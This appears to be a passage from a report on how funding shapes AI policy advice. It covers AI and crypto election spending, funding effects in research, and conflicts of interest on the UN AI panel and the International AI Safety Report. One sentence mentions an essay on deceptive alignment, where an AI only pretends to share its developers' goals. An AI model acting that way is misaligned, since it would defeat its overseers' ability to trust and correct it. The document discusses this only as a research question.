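Most of the election spending reported for crypto and AI super PACs combined was crypto money. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races that had been called by the next morning. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million total to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

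Counting AI and crypto spending together also distorts judgements of success. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the two industries had "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries. Yet by July only one candidate supported by Leading the Future had lost anywhere, according to CNBC, while crypto groups had spent $10.3 million unsuccessfully opposing one Illinois Senate candidate. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds a super PAC that works mainly on AI regulation, so its spending belongs with AI spending even though the money comes from crypto.

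Spending totals can mislead when they cover different periods or different numbers of companies. The $37 million for American lobbying covers three companies over 11 quarters, and the €151 million for Europe covers hundreds of companies over one year, so the figures don't show that companies care four times as much about Brussels. Grant totals can mislead in the same way, since Georgetown's $55 million was for five years, or $11 million a year.

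Comparing the $180 million with the $48 million sets money that donors gave against money that safety groups and donors spent. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

Even careful reporters disagree about how much AI groups spent on a single race. In June 2026 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used election filings to calculate that the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of about $23 million, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First. Fortune (2026) reported $27 million and said that "two AI companies" had spent it, though super PACs bought the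 advertisements and Anthropic's corporate gifts could not be used to pay for them. The totals probably differ because they include different groups and dates, but all of them are extraordinary for one seat.

### Did the spending work?

Public First, which backed Bores, spent nearly twice as much on his race as Leading the Future, but he came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher then said of the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future kept out the candidate it opposed, but another supporter of regulation won the seat. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped raise the issue of AI.

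The general election on 3 November was a broader test. The table uses White's figures and excludes spending by crypto groups. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned against left-wing politicians who would regulate it.

| Race | Who spent | On what | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
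| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First's network | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | Buckhout lost |
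| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First's network | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First's network | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts won |

The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million, while White puts it at $4.1 million. Public First called the national result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

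Party explains these results better than AI money does. Nearly every Republican in the table lost, including one Public First had helped. Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). A Republican whom AI groups had ignored would have done badly too. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

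In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, even though they write for the Center for AI Safety, whose side did well and had reason to claim a strong effect. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though more people named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. They also mention that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports pro-regulation candidates, won all six races it spent in. That record would be impressive if most of those candidates had been expected to lose.

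Before the election, Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that success would mean that candidates who took AI industry money and opposed real regulation lost, and that people clearly understood the money as a central reason. She deserves credit for setting a test that her side could fail. The first condition was met in South Carolina, but the second hasn't been, because the Democratic wave explains the result at least as well.

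A political group's win rate can overstate its influence, because many groups give money to candidates who were going to win anyway. White shows this with Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. By July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, and before November it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. It likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. Public First also had an excellent primary record, winning every race it entered except Bores's.

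Supporting a candidate who is certain to win can still be worthwhile, because the new member of Congress may be grateful and more willing to take a supporter's call than a stranger's. A large unspent fund can also influence policy if politicians drop a bill for fear of becoming its next target. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described Leading the Future's reserves in July as a sign that the biggest spending might still be to come, but the super PAC held back. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November, which would weaken this kind of influence.

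Election results can't measure that fear. Researchers could test for it better by looking for lawmakers who supported an AI bill, saw Leading the Future spend heavily against someone like Bores, and then withdrew their support without offering a new argument. They would also need to look for lawmakers who adopted AI safeguards after Public First offered help. A change of position isn't proof on its own, since public opinion on AI was moving quickly throughout 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That is surprising because his company's president had given so much of it, but it is only one person's opinion.

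### Money and international bodies

Nearly all this evidence is American, and very little of it bears directly on international governance. The election spending is not evidence that anyone paid to change a UN assessment, a summit declaration or a technical standard. It matters abroad mainly through the laws Congress passes. Donors want some laws, such as the tighter chip export controls that Anthropic proposes, for their effects abroad.

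The EU register covers lobbying on the AI Act but doesn't separate it from lobbying on other laws. An investigator would also need to know who pays for the secretariats of bodies such as the UN's scientific panel, who employs the outside experts, and who covers their travel. National delegations should disclose any members whose salaries come from a company or foundation, and standards committees should do the same for the people who draft their texts.

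A company might spend little to influence an international standard. If five engineers who each cost it $400,000 a year spend a tenth of their time on the standard, the company spends $200,000 a year, less than 3% of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in one quarter. Those engineers might decide how a legal duty works in dozens of countries, but American lobbying reports wouldn't normally include the expense, because a standards committee isn't a government office.

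## Checking whether money changed the advice

A sponsor and the expert it pays usually agree. The money may have changed the expert's view, perhaps without the expert noticing, or the sponsor may have picked someone who already agreed with it. Critics of sponsored research tend to assume the money changed the researchers' views, while the researchers nearly always say they held those views already. An official who reads only the final advice can't tell who is right.

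Advice is worth less if the sponsor's money changed the expert's mind. If the sponsor instead chose an expert who already agreed with it, the advice may be no worse, but officials may hear it more often than it deserves.

### Telling influence from selection

To check whether money changed the advice, an investigator can compare how the views of experts who took it changed with how the views of similar experts who took none changed over the same period. The second group is needed because the evidence may have changed too. Suppose support for licensing advanced AI falls from 60% to 40% among researchers who accept grants from a developer, and from 60% to 45% among those who don't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the money accounts for about 5 of the 20 points.

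The best comparison group would be people who applied for the same grants and narrowly missed them, because they also wanted the money and were nearly good enough to get it. Even then, researchers who hope for a grant may soften their views before they apply, and comparing their views just before and after the grant would miss that change.

Money can also change what people study without changing any conclusion they reach. An investigator should look for topics that researchers dropped after the funding began. This takes more work, because abandoned projects don't show up in databases of published papers. Old grant proposals and conference talks are better places to look.

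*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared policy advice before and after corporate grants. It matched grants from the foundations of large American companies with the comments that companies and non-profits sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if that company's foundation had given it a grant in the previous year. Their comments were also most alike just after a grant. Both patterns held after accounting for how often each company and non-profit usually commented on the same rules and how similar their comments usually were.

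Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In "comments for sale", non-profits change what they tell regulators in return for money. In "comments facilitation", the company finds a non-profit that already agrees with it and pays for it to speak up. The timing makes the second explanation less plausible on its own, because the company would have to find each non-profit just when the two happened to agree most, though Bertrand and colleagues accept that this is possible.

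One of their examples looks more like influence. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of the gift, the association began calling the evidence "unclear". It would help to know whether dental associations that got nothing from Coca-Cola changed their wording too.

### How selection can distort a debate

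Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split on whether a kind of AI model is safe to release, and each publishes one paper a year. A developer then gives 25 of the optimists enough money to publish three papers a year each. The optimists now produce 100 papers a year and the pessimists 50. Nobody has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe, but an official who counts papers will think that two-thirds of the experts consider such models safe.

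Officials can make the same mistake with public comments. They expect non-profits and companies to have different interests, so they take agreement between the two seriously. Bertrand and colleagues found that regulators' explanations of their final rules were closer to a company's comment when a non-profit the company had recently funded also commented. If the regulators didn't know about the grant, they probably gave the agreement too much weight, even if the non-profit was sincere. The pesticide maker Monsanto seems to have understood this. In a leaked email about outside advocates the company was funding, an executive wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

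### Tobacco and drug research

Health researchers have measured the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored work to favour the sponsor, in far more detail than anyone has for AI. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors judged the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of them.

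Barnes and Bero then allowed for each review's quality, topic and year, and for whether it was peer reviewed. The odds of finding no harm were 88.4 times as high when an author had industry ties. If 10% of independent reviews found no harm, for example, this would mean that about 91% of industry-linked reviews did, making that conclusion about 9 times as likely, not 88. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the bottom of that range would put the industry-linked figure at about 65%.

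The study can't show whether industry money changed authors' views or went to people who already held them, because it compares different authors and doesn't follow anyone over time. Tobacco companies had a strong incentive to seek out scientists who already doubted the danger. In either case, the industry-linked reviews would have misled a health minister who relied on them.

The effect in drug research is smaller, but the evidence for it is much broader. Cochrane's review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), led by Andreas Lundh, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

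Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rates the evidence for this second figure as low quality. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion about a drug, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

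Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reader using the usual quality checklist would therefore have missed the problem. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. A company can also choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, which the checklist may not catch. Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

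The share of funding that comes from industry may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 prominent trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work.

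Some studies find no significant funding effect, including *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre. But 80% of its industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions, compared with 64% of those with other declared funders. The ratio, 1.26, is not far from Cochrane's 1.34. Only 11 trials had declared funders outside industry, so the review was too small to tell a moderate effect from chance.

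### Industry money in AI research

There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for AI. Producing one would be difficult because AI papers seldom test roughly the same question many times over, as drug trials do. Most studies measure how common industry ties are, or what happens to the papers with them.

Ties to industry are common. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked 58,687 papers on language processing and found at least one author from industry on 28% of them, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They treat every such tie as a conflict of interest, but don't claim that it biased the paper. They suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would be much more informative than another count.

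Sponsored papers also get more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year of data. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may back the best researchers, or their money may pay for experiments that others can't afford. The study didn't examine whether the papers' conclusions suited the sponsors.

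Free computing is a subtler kind of funding. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers that referred to large AI models. Researchers who had cloud credits from a company were less likely to work with models that anyone can download, and seemed to rely more on closed ones. The credits may have steered them, since a company's credits usually pay for that company's own services. But researchers who already planned to use a closed model had the best reason to apply for credits, so the paper rightly describes its results as associations.

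*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring which topics companies avoid. It sorts 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Their researchers used to study bias in the models' output, but eventually only university researchers did.

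Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, and they may be right about bias research. But only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation if universities neglected these problems almost as much. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't get the data. The study covers only published papers, so a company may have researched a problem thoroughly without publishing the results.

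The most detailed study of undisclosed ties is about social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. The paper itself disclosed a tie in only 20% of cases. The definition is broad, since a paper about Twitter counts if one author has a past project with Microsoft. Still, the journals' rules required authors to disclose such ties.

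Industry ties were unusually common in papers on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies wanted people to blame users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' priorities or supported researchers whose priorities already suited the companies.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that scientists generally know they should declare payments and shares, but are less consistent about declaring past funding, collaboration and special access to data. AI researchers who depend on a developer for early access to its models should declare that too, because they may fear losing the access more than losing a grant.

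### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in public comments. They searched the US *Federal Register* for notices about AI and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to a published response such as a report or guidance. Those notices had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, then duplicates from mass campaigns and files they couldn't read. They analysed the remaining 2,664.

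They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find every citation, including links and footnotes. To test it, they marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of these, depending on the type, and about four-fifths of the citations it identified were correct. This is accurate enough to detect large differences between groups but not small ones. They then sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites.

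The table shows how many citations each group includes relative to businesses, for comments of the same length. A figure of 2 means twice as many as a business would include.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
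| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A comment of typical length cited about four sources if it came from a business and nearly ten if it came from a university. Businesses relied mostly on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles and 94% fewer legal sources than websites.

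Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. They had expected businesses to do this most, as the food industry did in an earlier study of health policy, but found no reliable difference between the groups. More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once. Thirty-eight of them (13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups) made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. The count may understate self-citation by companies, because it is easier to tell who wrote a research article than who wrote a web page.

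Businesses cited less than every other type of organisation, so Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone allow information capture. They suggest that any such risk comes from the few organisations that repeatedly cite their own work.

The method has some limitations. The researchers excluded any attachment after the first, including appended reports. A company that wanted to overwhelm an agency with data might well put the data there, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. The researchers also didn't analyse how commenters used their sources, or whether regulators took any notice. They sorted commenters by type of organisation and not by funder, so a non-profit that a company had paid to comment would count as civil society. Bertrand and colleagues' results suggest this could matter a lot.

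I would also be cautious about the description of civil society groups as honest brokers, because a commenter can cite 20 varied sources and use all of them to argue for a single policy.

### How much to discount interested advice

An official who knows that an adviser has an interest should give the advice less weight, but not ignore it. How much less depends on how often the adviser would endorse a policy that was right and how often they would endorse one that was wrong.

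Suppose an independent adviser reviews 200 proposed policies, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong, and endorses 80 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 100 endorsed policies, 80 are right, so an endorsement raises the chance that a policy is right from 50% to 80%.

An adviser who profits from such policies might endorse 90 of the right ones and 70 of the wrong ones, so 90 of 160 endorsements, or 56%, would be right. An adviser who loses money from them might endorse only 60 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so 60 of 65 endorsements, or 92%, would be right. The table also shows what the official should believe if the adviser declines to endorse a policy.

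| Adviser | Endorses right policies | Endorses wrong policies | Chance the policy is right after an endorsement | Chance after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Gains from the policy | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Loses from the policy | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

An adviser who stands to gain from a policy is still worth hearing. Their endorsement should change an official's view only slightly, but their refusal to endorse the policy is nearly as informative as a refusal from someone with no stake. For example, officials should take notice if a trade association that welcomes almost every exemption opposes one as too generous. An adviser's opinion is useless only if they endorse right and wrong policies equally often.

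The discount applies only to what the official has to take on trust, and not to test results that other people can repeat.

Hidden funding does the most damage when advisers appear to agree independently. Suppose a company that stands to gain from a policy endorses it, and so does a non-profit that seems to have no stake. Based on the figures in the table, the official should now be 84% confident. But if the company paid the non-profit, and the non-profit would have repeated whatever the company said, its endorsement adds nothing and the correct figure is still 56%.

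In AI policy it is often hard to tell which policies would benefit an adviser. When a frontier developer supports strict licensing, one official might reason that licences cost the developer money, and become 92% confident that licensing is right. Another might think the developer wants to keep out smaller rivals, and be only 56% confident. The officials disagree only about the company's motives. Their percentages are also guesses unless someone has checked the adviser's record on policies whose results are now known.

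### Researchers funded by safety philanthropies

The same questions apply to researchers who depend on Coefficient Giving and similar funders. Their grants might have made them more worried about AI, or the funders might have chosen people who were already worried. No published study appears to test this. Trišović and Sivaloganathan include grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in their data, but they group philanthropies with companies as private funders. They also study which models researchers use, not what researchers believe.

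Selection must explain a good deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote about the dangers of advanced AI in the early 2000s, more than ten years before Open Philanthropy made large grants on the subject. Funders of safety research also openly look for people who take those dangers seriously. So the money didn't create the belief, although it has probably increased the number of people paid to work on the dangers, as in the example of the 100 researchers.

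Funding may also influence what experts conclude. When one funder dominates a field, people who fall out with it have few alternatives, and someone who concludes that the risks are small may undermine the case for their own job. However, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest in 2023 for arguments that might change its own views on AI. One of the winning essays argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, was less than 1% likely by default. That is a good sign, but one prize is a much weaker incentive than years of salary.

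Until somebody does the research, officials have no reason to assume that safety grants distort advice as badly as tobacco money did, or that they don't distort it at all. They can treat warnings from a safety group's grantees as they would reassurance from a developer's grantees, and pay special attention when either set of grantees reports something its funder won't like.

A proper study would be easier here than in many fields, because safety researchers have posted dated forecasts and arguments on public forums for years. An investigator could compare what people wrote before and after their first grant, and check which questions they stopped asking. Coefficient Giving could supply a comparison group by sharing, in confidence, the names of applicants it narrowly turned down. AI companies that give research grants and computing credits could do the same.

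## Examining the procedures of advisory and rule-drafting bodies

Nobody has yet measured how much funding affects what AI experts tell governments, but officials can find out how an expert body works without waiting for that research. Good procedures limit the damage one biased member can do, and they leave records that outsiders can use to check a complaint. Seven questions cover most of what matters:

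1. Who picks the members, and from which candidates?
2. Who pays for the work, how much, and on what conditions?
3. Who decides which topics to cover?
4. Whose evidence does the body accept, and how does it treat evidence from interested parties?
5. What happens when members disagree?
6. Who approves the final text?
7. What happens to a member with a conflict of interest?

Bad answers don't prove that anyone has captured the body. They do mean that outsiders would struggle to notice if someone had.

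### Who picks and pays the UN's scientific panel

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations says it judged them on expertise, sought a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. Secretary-General António Guterres then put forward exactly 40 names, so the General Assembly had no other candidates to choose from. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed, according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*.

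Most of the power therefore lay with Guterres's office, which has explained its criteria but not why it preferred one qualified applicant to another. The 40 members include a philosopher, a journalist, a physicist who studies radiation in space and a former chief economist of a sovereign wealth fund, and few of them became known for warning about AI catastrophes. The group at least doesn't look like Team B, the 1976 intelligence panel whose organisers picked people for their pessimistic view of Soviet aims.

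Four panel members have their main jobs at American technology companies, as Tony Oweke pointed out for the Council on Foreign Relations. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the companies as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. But counting only American employers misses many other ties to industry. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, Román Orús co-founded the AI company Multiverse Computing, and at least four others have founded or run smaller firms.

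Only four of the panel's 40 members were company employees, but the panel divided its work among seven groups. If each member joined one group, the average group had five or six people, and two company employees who chose the same group would have made up about a third of it. Outsiders therefore need to know who worked on which chapter.

Funding is harder to assess. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded from the fortune of eBay's founder, but gives no amounts. If the panel's budget were $5 million, it could easily manage without $50,000 from the fund, but it could not manage without $3 million, and its members would know that.

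At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) in June, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings. This was not improper, but it would be better if the chair of an independent panel didn't have to ask for money from governments that its findings may embarrass.

Oweke also describes a dispute over the secretariat. UN agencies compete for donors and for control of AI policy, and governments didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates it, while nine rapporteurs come from other UN bodies. Three people from the United Nations University help with the drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration, which is a sensible way to stop the UN from steering the text.

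### Whose topics and whose evidence?

Bengio told the General Assembly that the whole panel chose its seven themes, which range from the science of AI to child safety, by looking for the issues most relevant to policy. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each theme, made urgent decisions about the text in weekly meetings that any member could attend. The process was fairly open for a panel that had to write its report in about a month and a half.

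However, it was open only to members. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden object that readers of the panel's report can't tell why some topics were given priority. They think the report focuses too much on the most advanced AI and on catastrophes, and too little on the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity.

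The contents page only partly supports this complaint. The chapter on human rights, information and democracy and the one on security and the environment each run to about three pages, and roughly two more cover culture, personal autonomy and child safety. But chapters of equal length can still differ in prominence, and the panel didn't explain its ranking, which it could have done in a few paragraphs.

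Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's account of AI hides the responsibility of the people who build it, although he approves of a passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

Tucker and colleagues' stronger point is that the panel relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. One example is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That figure seems to come from METR, a non-profit that tests models. METR isn't a developer, but it needs developers' cooperation for some of its work.

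The panel could hardly have avoided using such evidence. As Ressa told journalists at a United Nations briefing on 1 July, developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and "everyone else gets what they choose to share". But the panel could label its sources. Readers should be able to see at a glance whether a claim rests on a company's own test, an outsider's test of a model the company supplied, or an experiment that anyone can repeat.

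The report also seems to have had no formal round of outside review. Bengio said the panel might set up a way to consult other experts in future. A panel with an annual deadline can't copy the IPCC's large review process, but it could send each chapter to ten critics and publish their comments.

### Disagreement and approval

Ressa told the General Assembly that any panel member could refuse to support a formulation and that "dissent stays visible". Dissent may have been visible to the other members, but, as Tucker and colleagues complain, readers of the published report learn only that there was broad agreement and that no member has to endorse every point.

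This makes one of Ressa's claims hard to accept. She called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. That would be right if everyone who disagreed thought the text understated the danger. A member who thought it exaggerated the danger could equally call the findings the ceiling. Ressa also described the contents as the minimum that all members agree on, which goes further than the report's own disclaimer.

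The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that experts draft the annual report and a separate advisory council review it. Two-thirds of the council would have to approve the text, and members who disagreed could add footnotes. This would stop one or two people from blocking a finding, but it would also let the council, whose purpose was partly political legitimacy, veto the experts' findings.

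Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the UN panel's conclusions as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel has a good answer, since the UN says it neither reviews nor approves the findings, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content. Bengio said people with IPCC experience had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted".

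Both of the panel's co-chairs refused to recommend policies when journalists pressed them, but Ressa also told governments that "the window to act is open" and that the panel was asking them to act. Urging governments to act without saying how is a mild kind of advocacy, and a government that thinks the risks are small may still notice it.

### The panel's conflicts of interest

According to the UN, panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They have also promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. But the UN hasn't published their declarations, and the General Assembly's resolution left the panel without rules of procedure. Oweke contrasts this with the IPCC, where governments jointly adopt the conflict-of-interest rules.

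At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the panel handles conflicts of interest in practice, since many members have ties to technology companies. Ressa answered delegates' questions about independence by listing four safeguards: a balanced membership, members who serve as individuals, collective drafting, and continued contact with every region. None of these covers the case of a Meta employee helping to write a passage about Meta.

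Tucker and colleagues say the missing information "is not evidence of capture". They want it because nobody can rule out capture without it. Their own article is a good example of disclosure. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The authors and the editor disclosed these facts, so readers can take them into account.

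The dispute sharpened in September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported for the British news site Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products it assesses. Ahmed also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement strengthens the case for public declarations, but to show capture, a critic would need to find a passage that the ties made worse. The report does few obvious favours to AI companies. It warns that a small number of firms have too much control over the technology, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. But some early funders of OpenAI and Anthropic also fund safety research, so a critic could suspect that these donors welcomed the warnings. The same tie can therefore support opposite accusations, and only the drafting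 records could show whether either is true.

The panel doesn't appear to have published any declarations or a recusal rule since then. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, which leaves time to publish both. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from the InterAcademy Partnership of science academies, explains why it should: allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

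### The International AI Safety Report

The other main scientific assessment gives one person, its chair, much more power. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures that governed the first edition. The chair appointed the writers and had the final say over the scope and wording. Governments nominated an advisory panel that could comment on drafts. Members who still disagreed at the end could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

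Bengio has been the chair from the start, so anyone who thinks the report is too alarming or too timid knows who is responsible. But this also means the report depends heavily on his judgement. It is also close to one government. Britain commissioned it and owns the copyright, and the UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until the report finds a permanent home. Britain's AI Security Institute now shares the secretariat work with Mila, a research institute that Bengio founded.

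More than 30 people, mostly from universities and non-profits, wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen companies reviewed a draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. So did 30 organisations listed as civil society, though one of these, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry. The writers had full discretion over which comments to accept.

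Letting companies review a text but not write it is a good compromise, because they can correct mistakes about their own systems without deciding what readers learn. It would work better if the secretariat published the companies' comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the writers removed a sentence because it was wrong or because a company disliked it.

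The 2024 procedures also call for openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition lists contributors' employers but not who funds those employers or what shares the contributors own. This matters for safety philanthropy as well as industry, since Coefficient Giving has supported several of the listed research groups.

Bengio and colleagues handled the choice of topics better than the UN panel. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and said openly that this meant dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They explained that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that others, including the UN panel, were covering the broader concerns. Readers who care most about bias may dislike the decision, but they can dispute the reasons given for it.

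The two assessments aren't independent. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the report. An official who finds the same conclusion in both therefore has weaker evidence for it than two independent assessments would provide.

### A commission of executives

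News of a very different body, the AI for Good Global Commission, emerged in the same week that the UN panel released its findings. The UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, convened the commission, which first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that its co-chairs were Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. The members included a co-founder of Anthropic, the president of Estonia, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

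Benioff is clearly not a neutral scientist, so the commission is in one sense more open about its interests than a panel whose members declare theirs privately. A body of executives can be useful when governments want promises from companies, because its members can keep them. The danger is that the public will confuse the commission with the panel, because both operate under the UN's name, the ITU supplied two of the panel's rapporteurs, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the panel while Benioff, its chief executive, co-chairs the commission. The UN should make sure that nobody can present the commission's views as the panel's findings.

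### How the EU wrote its code of practice

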